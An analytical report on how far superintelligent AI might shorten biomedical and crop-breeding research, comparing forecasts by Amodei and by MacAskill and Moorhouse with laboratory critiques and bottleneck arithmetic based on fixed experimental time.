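# How much superintelligent AI could shorten biomedical and agricultural research

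## What the forecasts measure and how long research takes without AI

A new drug usually takes about 12 to 15 years to go from research to approval, and a new crop variety takes about 10 to 15 years from the first cross to registration. Forecasters disagree widely about how much of this time artificial intelligence (AI) could save. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to bring as much as a century of biological progress within five to ten years. Other estimates are much more modest. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), a policy paper in favour of AI in the life sciences, cites an analysis in which AI tools shorten the clinical phase of drug development by somewhat more than 20 percent. Roland (2026) reviewed recent industry data in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* and found signs of AI's effect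 on the success rates of small companies, but none on the overall speed of development.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The 20 percent figure is for tools like today's, while the century of progress assumes AI more capable than any human scientist. The 20 percent also measures time saved on trials rather than total progress.

### Terms

Superintelligent AI means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system could plan an experiment better than any biologist, but the cells would still divide at their usual rate.

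The speed-up factor is the time a result takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a vaccine that would have taken ten years takes two with AI, the factor is five.

Fixed time is the part of a project that more thinking cannot shorten. A trial of whether a drug prevents hip fractures over three years has to follow its patients for three years. Winter wheat will not flower until it has gone through a cold spell. *Faster, Smarter, Precise*, a review of crop breeding methods (Mladenov, Šućur and colleagues, 2026), lists this need for cold among the constraints that breeders cannot get around "simply by intensifying effort within a season". But fixed time depends on the method. Breeders can get several generations a year out of some crops by moving the plants from the field into a lit growth chamber, so a better method may remove a wait that could not be shortened under the old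 one.

Serial steps must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. A wheat breeder lets plants pollinate themselves for several generations until they breed true, and can't sow the fifth generation before harvesting the fourth. Parallel steps can happen at the same time, as when the breeder tests the finished lines at twenty sites in a single summer.

Throughput is the number of experiments or candidates that researchers handle in a given time, not how long each one takes. *Plant Variety Protection* describes a commercial maize breeder in the United States who crosses 10 to 15 selected parents, raises more than 150,000 offspring and evaluates them over six to seven years. Raising twice as many plants would improve the breeder's chance of finding an outstanding one, but evaluating them would still take six to seven years. In medicine, according to *Brief Overview of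 Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, screening 10,000 compounds yields one or two approved drugs.

A gain in one laboratory technique does not necessarily lead to a gain in new medicines. By OpenAI's figures, combinatorial chemistry (the mass production of test compounds) has improved 800-fold and DNA sequencing a billion-fold, yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. That decline is in output per dollar, not in the speed of research.

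### The stages of the two pipelines

A drug passes through these stages:

1. Target identification and validation: researchers find a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug could act on to change the disease.
2. Screening: they test large collections of compounds against the target and keep the "hits".
3. Lead optimisation: chemists alter the hits until one of them is fit to be a drug candidate.
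4. Preclinical testing: the candidate goes into cells and animals, mainly to check its safety.
5. Phase 1: a small number of people take the drug for the first time.
6. Phase 2: patients take it, and researchers look for an effect and a suitable dose.
7. Phase 3: large trials compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment.
8. Regulatory review: an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the data and decides.

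For a self-pollinating crop such as wheat or rice the list is shorter. The years are those of Mladenov and colleagues.

1. Crossing: the breeder chooses two parent plants and combines them.
2. Inbreeding: the offspring pollinate themselves for four to eight generations until they breed true (three to seven years, with the crossing).
3. Field trials: the surviving lines grow at several sites over several seasons (four to five years).
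4. Seed increase and registration: growers multiply the seed while an official body tests the variety (one to three years).

The ranges add up to 8 to 15 years, close to the 10 to 15 years that the same authors give as routine. Both lists stop when a product becomes legal to sell, and patients and farmers may wait much longer to get it.

### How well the totals hold up

OpenAI's figure of 12 to 15 years for a drug is more a convention than a measurement. *Trained Immunity*, a paper on drug discovery in immunology, gives 10 to 15. Studies of actual products find similar times if they start counting at a similar point. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies that each brought a biological drug to market alone, and reports a median of 13.5 years from first financing to FDA approval. The sample is small, and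 its middle half ranges from 5.7 to 15.2 years. Patents provide a larger sample. For drugs launched in 2024, the median time from first patent filing to launch was 14 years, according to Levy in *IQVIA 2025 report sizes up trends in new drug launches, other areas*.

The total depends on where the count starts. ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, cites averages of 31 months for the non-clinical phase and 95 months for the clinical phase, or ten and a half years in all. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, started the count much earlier. For the target of each of 138 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014, they plotted the cumulative number of scientific publications over time, which typically gives an S-shaped curve. They set the start of research at the point where publishing accelerates most, and called the target "established"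 where the exponential growth ends. They could fit the curve for 102 of the drugs. The median time from the start of research to approval was 36 years, of which only about the last eight came after the first clinical trial. Two older studies that they discuss counted from a landmark discovery instead, and found 25 and 22 years.

So the familiar 12 to 15 years covers roughly the last third of a longer history. None of the 102 drugs won approval before its target was established, and those that entered trials early spent an average of 11.5 years in them, compared with 8.5 for the others. McNamee and colleagues caution that this does not prove that immature science makes drugs fail. It does suggest that much of the wait is for basic knowledge, and more intelligence might help a great deal in producing that.

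The evidence for crops is thinner, and many of the totals come from reviews that cite earlier reviews. *Improving global food security through accelerated plant breeding* gives at least ten years for a new rice variety, and *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* gives 12 to 15 years for a new cultivar in general. *Tef as a case for investment in orphan crop breeding* describes a longer, well-documented project to improve tef, an Ethiopian cereal, over the 18 years from 2006 to 2023, but this span runs from the search for useful traits to the delivery of seed. Challinor, Koehler and colleagues (2016), in *Current warming will reduce yields unless maize breeding and seed systems adapt*, put the total for breeding, delivery and adoption by African farmers at up to 30 years. They also complained that breeding programmes record their own timelines poorly.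 The usual figure of 10 to 15 years is a reasonable but rough estimate for breeding alone.

### One product, one disease, a century of progress

Forecasts often slide between three quantities that need not move together.

The pipeline totals above cover the time to develop one product, but the time to cure a disease also includes work on products that fail or help only a little. According to OpenAI, 7.9 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved. For multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* reports a median of nine years from a drug's first animal study to approval, and eleven years to failure in the clinic. The drugs in that sample were first studied in animals between 1979 and 2019, and four decades of attempts have produced a range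 of drugs that slow the disease but no cure.

Sometimes a single product nearly solves a medical problem. A course of tablets can now cure hepatitis C, and sofosbuvir, approved in 2013, is one of the drugs that made this possible. McNamee and colleagues date the start of research on its target to 1986. Research on the protein behind cystic fibrosis took off in 1976 by their measure, before anyone had isolated the gene. The first drug to act on that protein, ivacaftor, came in 2012, but it worked only in patients with certain mutations, and most of the others had to wait for later combinations. A correct forecast for "a drug for cystic fibrosis" would therefore have been years earlier than a correct forecast for "a treatment for nearly everyone with cystic fibrosis".

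"Years of progress" is the least precise of the three. It means the amount researchers would have achieved in that many years without AI, but the amount achieved in a year has varied. According to OpenAI's paper, infections caused about a third of deaths in the United States in 1900, and global life expectancy has since risen by more than 30 years. The gains came unevenly. Nearly two-thirds of the antibiotic classes still in use date from the 1940s to the 1960s. The meaning of "a century of progress" therefore depends on whether it assumes, for example, the pace of 1950 or that of 2020.

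The forecasts also depend on how progress is measured. Drug companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. At that rate, a century would produce about 7,900 drugs, and launching that many in a decade would take about 790 a year. Life expectancy is a different measure, because several thousand more drugs like today's might add few years to the average life, while a single drug that slowed ageing might add many.

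The amount of progress can rise without any single product arriving sooner. Suppose AI supplied ten times as many good candidates as human researchers do now, and each still spent ten years in trials. Patients would notice no difference for the first ten years, and then ten times as many new treatments would arrive each year. The speed-up factor on the trials, measured per product, would still be one. This example assumes there are enough patients, clinics and money to test all the candidates in parallel. It fails wherever the next good idea depends on the result of the last trial.

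### The forecast without AI

A speed-up factor compares how long research would take with AI and without it. The time without AI is itself a forecast, about a world that nobody will observe. For the near future, forecasters can extrapolate from drugs already in development. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) forecasts 70 to 80 new drugs a year over the next five years, based on the number of molecules in late-stage trials and the share that has succeeded in the past. This method works because the drugs that will launch in 2030 already exist, but it is of little use for forecasting 2060. Over longer periods, forecasters have to choose which trend to extend, and the trends differ. The number of new drugs per dollar is falling, while the number of launches has held up because companies spend more.

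When there is no pipeline to count, forecasters ask specialists what year they expect a result, such as an effective treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and take the median answer, or a single author picks a date based on general knowledge of the field. The date is a guess, and the estimated speed-up depends directly on it. The speed-up factor is S = B / A, where B is the time without AI and A is the time with it. If A is ten years, S is 2.5 when B is 25 years, 5 when B is 50 years, and 10 when B is 100 years. Over that range, a forecaster who is right about A can still be wrong about S by a factor of four.

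The choice of starting point causes a similar problem even for products that already exist. If AI reduced everything before the first human trial to one year and left the following eight years unchanged, a timeline that starts from the first surge of research on the target, as McNamee and colleagues' does, would shrink from 36 years to nine, a factor of four. The usual product timeline of about 13 years would shrink by a factor of about 1.4, and clinical development alone would not shorten at all. *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK* mentions a review that estimated the most likely time from research to practice at 17 years, although the underlying studies defined the start and end in widely varying ways.

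Development times also vary widely around the average. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median clinical development time of 7.3 years for the medicines it covers, but two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months and the antibiotic oritavancin took 223 months, more than 18 years. Comparing AI's best case with oritavancin would therefore give a larger speed-up factor than comparing it with the median.

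The baseline also changes over time. *Development Time and Patent Extension for Prescription Drugs in Canada* (Lexchin, 2020) found that the mean time from patent filing to approval in Canada rose from about six years for drugs approved in 2009 to about eleven and a half for those approved in 2018. Worldwide, after some years of improvement, clinical development reached a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Crop breeding, by contrast, has become faster. In *Breeding 5.0*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues credit selection by DNA markers with cutting the development of a new variety from 10–15 years to 5–8. If that is right for a given crop, a forecaster who promises a new variety in five years with AI is promising a much smaller saving than the textbook total would suggest.

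### When the clock starts

Most forecasts of this kind count years from the arrival of superintelligent AI, not from today. People disagree about when it will arrive, so two people who both expect the research to take ten years after that can still differ by decades on the year it will finish.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This is close to this report's definition of superintelligent AI. They describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which again leaves out manual work in laboratories and fields. They also expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much.

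Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecast dates therefore depend on an uncertain measurement at one company and on extrapolation from it. Lifland and colleagues say they published in haste and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would overturn the main conclusions. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such an acceleration by November 2026 below 4 percent.

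## The case for a century of progress in a decade

There are two separate arguments that superintelligent AI, once it exists, would bring about a century of progress within ten years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues from the history of biology for a century of progress in biology and medicine. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse use an economic model of research in general to argue for a century of progress across all technology, which could happen with little progress in medicine.

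### Amodei's argument from major discoveries

The period in Amodei's forecast begins when powerful AI arrives. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials and directing laboratory staff or robots. In 2024 Amodei thought it might arrive as early as 2026. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition unchanged.

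Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and inventing methods, much as a professor does when directing graduate students.

In Amodei's account, a few discoveries produce most of the progress in biology, mainly tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. Examples are CRISPR, which edits genes in living cells, DNA sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T, which reprogrammes immune cells to attack a cancer. He guesses that perhaps one such discovery comes along each year and that together they drive more than half of all progress, though neither figure is based on a count.

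The overall speedup depends on how much progress comes from major discoveries. Suppose they account for half of progress and AI makes them ten times as frequent, while everything else continues at its old pace. Progress then runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times the old rate. That gives 55 years of progress in a decade, near the bottom of Amodei's range of 50 to 100. To reach 100, the other half has to speed up too. Amodei expects this because "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them". But it may follow slowly, since McNamee and colleagues found a median of 36 years between early research on a target and an approved drug.

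The next premise is that these discoveries depend on talent. Amodei gives three reasons: the same few people often make several of them, many could have been made years earlier, and the successful projects were often small and poorly funded. Each has another possible explanation. A researcher who makes one big discovery attracts money, equipment and gifted students, which make another discovery more likely. Small projects may look more productive than they are because the successes are famous and nobody keeps a list of the failures.

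CRISPR is the main example of a late discovery. Amodei says biologists had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. In the 1980s, however, they knew only that some bacteria had odd repeated stretches of DNA. A 2007 experiment showed that these repeats are part of an immune system, and by 2012 researchers had turned it into a programmable cutting tool. So only about five of the 25 years passed after biologists had confirmed what the system did. A cleverer biologist might have thought of the 2007 experiment much sooner, but would still have had to run it.

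Amodei also mentions promising work that other scientists failed to support for years, such as the research behind mRNA vaccines. In that case the talent already existed but was hard to recognise. Millions of AI biologists would produce far more proposals than laboratories could test, which would make choosing among them more difficult. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), a paper on what limits science once thinking becomes abundant, lists selection among the harder constraints, along with physical evidence, validation and trust.

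The last premise is that many of these discoveries, "perhaps most", do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds at once. Some do depend on others. For example, researchers came across the CRISPR repeats while sequencing bacterial DNA, so they needed sequencing first. Nobody can check what proportion of future discoveries will be independent.

Amodei cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. Yet John Jumper, who led its development, estimates that it made structural biology only about 5 to 10 percent more efficient, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026). Much of a structural biologist's work is not finding structures, and AlphaFold doesn't help with the rest. Amodei acknowledges that AlphaFold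 is a narrow tool, and his forecast is about AI that would do the rest of the work as well. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can outdo people on a hard biological problem, but it only weakly supports the prediction of a tenfold gain across biology.

### Why ten times and not a hundred

From these premises Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent. Five factors limit what more intelligence can achieve:

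- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help them much.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
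- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects slow experiments, poor data and complexity to limit progress in biology most, with human constraints mattering later, in clinical trials. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives more weight to human failings and institutions. Amodei also expects some of the limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might develop cell-culture tests that replace animal experiments.

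A hundred years of progress in a single year is unlikely because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. Amodei describes an unavoidable delay, since researchers have to complete some minimum number of rounds of experiments and each round takes some minimum time. A treatment that needs five year-long rounds would take five years however many AI biologists worked on it, but a thousand treatments could go through their rounds in parallel.

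Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. Progress would be a hundred times faster than normal in both cases if the 1,000 years took ten, but the longer period leaves time for successive rounds of experiments. For medicine, the argument also requires short trials, and Amodei thinks trials of drugs that work very well could take about a year from start to finish.

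Some readers think the forecast is too conservative, because AI would keep improving during those ten years and could design robots and instruments that make experiments faster. Amodei agrees that greater intelligence would gradually overcome the other limits on research, but he expects those limits to slow progress greatly at first. They disagree about how quickly that would change, and the history of biology offers little guidance because no one has ever had so much intelligence to apply to the field.

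### A reply from the laboratory

*Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) is McCarty's reply to Amodei, published in Asimov Press, where McCarty is a founding editor. McCarty shares the goal but thinks Amodei passes over the tools biologists would need first. The reply covers only work on cells, not animals, human disease or clinical trials. It concentrates on two obstacles: experiments are slow, and biologists do not understand cells well enough.

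Nearly every experiment in molecular biology involves copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. The price of synthetic DNA fell about 200-fold after 2000 but has not fallen since 2020, and the DNA for a single human protein costs several hundred dollars. Experiments also go wrong for reasons that are hard to work out by reasoning alone. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction.

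Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, biologists don't know what hundreds of genes do. They also cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium. When scientists deleted Akt1, an important gene, in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared normal. A simulated cell would let biologists run experiments at computer speed, but building one requires much more data from real cells. McCarty therefore doubts that biologists could make full use of a superintelligent AI today.

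Amodei concedes most of these difficulties, and McCarty agrees that AI would help to solve them. They differ mainly about what has to come first. McCarty has in mind AI that learns biology from large datasets, so the datasets must exist before it can do much. Amodei has in mind AI that would invent the missing instruments and collect the data, as human biologists do. If AI can do that, today's lack of data should slow progress at first but not limit it in the long run. One of McCarty's own examples supports this view. The Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping all the connections in a mouse's brain would take 17 years and cost $10 billion, but the non-profit E11 Bio hopes to develop technology that can do it for under $100 million.

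The delays that McCarty describes are also short compared with a decade. At a week per round, ten years allows about 520 consecutive rounds of DNA cloning. Faster-growing microbes might shorten each round by a day or two. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, doubles in under ten minutes, while *E. coli* takes about twenty. The leaking gasket is harder to dismiss, because AI without a body depends on people or robots to notice that something looks wrong in the dish. Animal experiments and trials are a greater obstacle still, because a decade has room for only a few rounds of them.

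### The argument from research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not ask which discoveries matter. They ask how much more research effort the world would need to advance ten times as fast, and whether AI could supply it. Their model is a common one in the economics of growth. If T is the level of technology and R is the amount of research effort, then

growth rate of T = α × R^λ × T^(−β)

where α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. With this value, a hundred times the effort gives only about 32 times the progress, since 100^0.75 ≈ 32. The exponent β, set at 2.4, allows for the way easy ideas run out, so that each advance takes more effort than the last. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the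 rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

Without AI, research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. In the model, technology then grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century. Technology is measured by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. "A century of progress" therefore means a 3.5-fold rise in productivity rather than a particular list of cures.

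To fit that rise into ten years, technology has to advance ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse work out the necessary effort in two steps:

1. Effort jumps at the start by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, which makes progress ten times as fast.
2. Effort then grows by 40 percent a year instead of 4, because easy ideas now run out ten times as fast. Over ten years this multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29.

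Together these make about 620. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, they calculate that it has to double roughly every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the equation exactly in continuous time gives about 2,700, but the difference is small compared with the AI growth they project.

So far the model treats research as pure thought. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse demand ten times more thinking again, or 10,000 times in all. A footnote shows one way to model this. It splits research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

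R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending in the United States. If P does not grow, C has to rise by a factor of 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800, to have the same effect as a 620-fold rise in both. The extra factor of ten is therefore reasonable if the formula is right.

To assess whether AI could supply that much thinking, MacAskill and Moorhouse project two cases for the decade after AI begins contributing as much to research as all human researchers combined.

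| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

In the conservative case, limits on electric power have stopped the growth of training runs, and AI does not speed up its own development. Even so, research effort grows a thousand times more than the 10,000-fold increase that the forecast requires. Without the allowance for experiments, the model would turn it into more than 300 years of progress in ten. (At one point the paper's text puts the conservative case at ten billion, but five times a year for ten years makes about ten million.)

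Recent data support rapid growth, at least for now. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. But growth in effective compute is not the same as growth in research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling the AI population is as good as doubling the number of researchers. This may overstate the gain if the extra copies all have the same ideas. It may also understate the gain, since developers could use the extra computing power to make each AI researcher smarter.

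### How far the answer moves

The result depends heavily on how much of research is thinking. In the table, only the exponent on thinking varies, and physical work and equipment stay at today's level.

| Exponent on thinking | Growth in thinking needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 620 times |
| 0.7 | 9,800 times |
| 0.5 | 380,000 times |
| 0.4 | 9.6 million times |
| 0.3 | 2 billion times |
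| 0.2 | 92 trillion times |

The conservative projection is far more than enough for the forecast at 0.7, but only just enough at 0.4. At 0.2, the forecast requires nearly all of the aggressive projection. The true value for drug development may well be lower than 0.7, because labour's share of spending includes the wages of technicians who handle cells and nurses who care for trial patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that human labour and thinking are not the same, but point out that AI could also take over some work that now counts as a non-labour expense.

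λ matters little by comparison. The requirement in the thinking-only model falls from 620 to about 290 if λ is 1, and rises to about 2,900 if λ is 0.5. The conservative projection meets all of these requirements.

The form of the equation matters more than either number. In the main model, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which researchers first do the tasks that can run in parallel and then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must follow one another. The growth rate then rises only with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying effort by 10 million raises the rate from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, or about 13 times the normal rate.

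That is still above the target of ten, but the effort reaches 10 million times only at the end of the decade. If it rises steadily to that level, growth averages about 10.6 percent a year, or seven times normal, which gives about 70 years of progress in the decade. This version also omits the effect of easy ideas running out. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that once this is included, the case for a century "no longer seems clear". They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, but that judgement depends as much on which equation is closer to the truth as on the growth of AI.

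A reader could accept MacAskill and Moorhouse's whole argument and still expect only a modest number of new treatments. They are confident partly because overall progress is an average across fields. Even with no progress at all in medicine, they argue, the world could still make a century of progress in a decade if fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced far enough. They expect progress in drug development to be less explosive because its experiments are slow or expensive.

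*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well researchers can remove the bottlenecks in checking results. The recent AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list fit this pattern. They include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, both of which a computer can check. The example from biology is AI that proposes new uses for existing drugs, and those proposals still need testing.

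### A cure for cancer in 2200

*The costs of caution*, an earlier essay from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, makes a simpler version of the argument from effort. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. With AI that can do their work, it could have hundreds of millions, all better than the best humans, which would multiply research effort more than a thousandfold. Anyone who expects a cure for cancer in, say, 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving. The essay mainly weighs these benefits against the dangers of advanced AI, and it still favours moving more slowly.

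MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation can be used to test whether a thousand times the research effort would bring a cure within years. Suppose the new researchers arrive in 2035, when the cure is 165 years of normal progress away, and effort jumps a thousandfold at once and then stays level. The first five years bring about 110 years of progress. But easy ideas run out, so the next five years add only about 20 more, and the world reaches the level normally expected in 2200 in about 2061. For the cure to arrive within a few years, effort has to keep growing after the jump. The essay predicts that it will, because AI would also be improving AI. The calculation is rough, since the values in the equation describe the whole economy rather than cancer research, and it leaves out the time that experiments take.

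Critics of the essay noted that designing a COVID-19 vaccine took very little time, while testing, manufacturing and distributing it took much longer. Defenders replied that a delay of a few years hardly matters, because if the research took no time and the rest took five years, the cure would arrive in 2040 instead of 2200. That is a fair answer for a single drug that works the first time. It is weaker if researchers need several trials in a row to find out which drug works, because each trial adds years.

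### Whether experiments can keep up

All three works assume that experiments and trials can either expand to match the supply of ideas or become largely unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Human workers would move into laboratories under AI direction, and robots would later replace them. Amodei relies on running many projects in parallel and on better animal models, cell models and simulations, which would reduce how many rounds of human trials a drug needs.

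Expansion is the easier of the two to imagine, since money can pay for laboratories and staff training, though both take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years before more AI effort turns into technology, which would delay the decade of rapid progress but not prevent it. Expansion lets more experiments run at once, but it doesn't shorten the ones that take a fixed amount of time.

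Researchers can eliminate an experiment's fixed time only by skipping the experiment. To replace it, a simulation or cell model must have high predictive validity, which researchers can establish only by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in real patients. For a disease that develops over decades, that comparison is also a slow experiment, unless there are enough old trial data to test the model on.

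## Why the slowest step sets the total speed-up

When AI speeds up one step of a project and the other steps take as long as before, the whole project speeds up by less than that step does. Extra thinking can't make up for slow experiments here, though it can in MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation. A chemist who designs a molecule in a day instead of a year saves almost a year, but the animal study that follows still takes as long as before.

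Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put this into a formula:

total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + fixed time

Compressible time is the time spent on work that AI can do faster, such as reading papers, analysing data or handling samples. The acceleration factor applies only to that work, while the speed-up factor applies to the whole project.

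Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on computers with many processors. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives it in a general form:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI accelerates, s is the speed-up of that share and S is the speed-up of the whole. If AI does the work that takes a fifth of the time 20 times faster, S is only 1.235. If AI did that work instantly, S would still be only 1.25, because four-fifths of the original time would remain.

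### A three-year laboratory project

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply their formula to an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. AI cannot shorten 3 of the laboratory months. They consider two levels of AI. The lower level does the thinking and the remaining laboratory work twice as fast, and the higher level does the thinking 100 times faster and the remaining laboratory work 25 times faster.

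| | Laboratory work unchanged | Laboratory work 2x | Laboratory work 25x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking unchanged | 36.0 months | 31.5 months | 27.4 months |
| Thinking 2x | 24.0 months | 19.5 months | 15.4 months |
| Thinking 100x | 12.2 months | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |

In the best case, the thinking shrinks to a quarter of a month and the compressible laboratory work to about a third of a month. With the 3 fixed months, the project takes 3.6 months, which is 10 times faster than before. Fixed time rises from 8 percent of the project to 83 percent.

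Faster AI would add little to the tenfold speed-up. Even if everything compressible took no time at all, the project would still last 3 months, which is a speed-up of 12 times. Doubling both accelerations, to 200 and 50, gives a speed-up of 10.9 times, and halving them gives 8.6. The fixed time matters much more. If 6 of the 12 laboratory months were fixed instead of 3, the speed-up would drop to 5.6 times, and if all 12 were fixed, as in a study that follows mice for a year, it would drop to 2.9. The tenfold result therefore depends mainly on the 3 fixed months, which Hebenstreit and colleagues assumed as an example.

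Amodei also expects major discoveries to come ten times faster, but the tenfold speed-up here is for one project that ends with a published paper. Most treatments need many such projects before anyone can start a clinical trial.

### Where 2x, 25x and 100x come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 for measured speed-ups and found 20 in 16 publications. Most were either low (below 3x) or high (above 10x for physical work and above 50x for thinking). They chose 2x, from the middle of the low group, to represent the AI of the time, and 25x and 100x, based on the high group, to represent future AI. In the journal version, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026) call these choices conservative, since 100x is below every value in the high group for thinking.

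But that group has only three members. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Another compared gene activity between samples in 5 minutes, while two university facilities quote 10 to 12 hours for the job. A third completed research projects that needed only a computer in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. The low group for thinking includes studies of consultants, office writers and programmers, who were not doing biomedical research.

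The 25x figure comes mostly from robotic laboratories. Some of those results measure throughput, because the robots handled many samples at once. Others are a company's claims about its own service or one student's anecdote. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that the high figures often come from optimised settings or small parts of a project, and that researchers are more likely to publish impressive results than disappointing ones.

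AI has improved a great deal since March 2025, so 100x may now be too low for some kinds of thinking. A higher factor would barely shorten a project with 3 fixed months, but an overestimate would matter more. If both factors were a tenth as large, the 36-month project would take 9 months, a speed-up of 4x instead of 10x.

### What eight senior researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues also gave a questionnaire to eight researchers who had led biomedical studies in leading journals. Each described one project and judged whether AI could have accelerated its parts by 100x or 25x. They were told to imagine very powerful AI that everyone used, including ethics committees and journal editors.

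Nearly all respondents thought the speed-up factors were too high for the scientific core of the work. All seven who answered the question on designing experiments said so, as did seven of eight each on running experiments and forming hypotheses. They were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork. Six of eight thought 100x was plausible or too low for writing the paper, and six of seven thought the same for ethics approval.

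Their projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one. Running experiments took about 20 of those months, getting the paper published took nearly 14, and reviewing the literature took 3. Hebenstreit and colleagues count the time spent on publication and ethics approval as thinking, although much of it is waiting. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review.

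The total speed-up depends heavily on this classification. Suppose a quarter of the experimental time in the average project is fixed, as in the 36-month example. With speed-ups of 100x and 25x for everything else, the project shrinks from 72 months to about 6. If publication and ethics approval took as long as they do now, the project would take almost 22 months, and the total speed-up would be 3.3x instead of 12x. Publication delays slow academic research more than they slow a company's drug programme, because the company can act on its own results without waiting for a journal.

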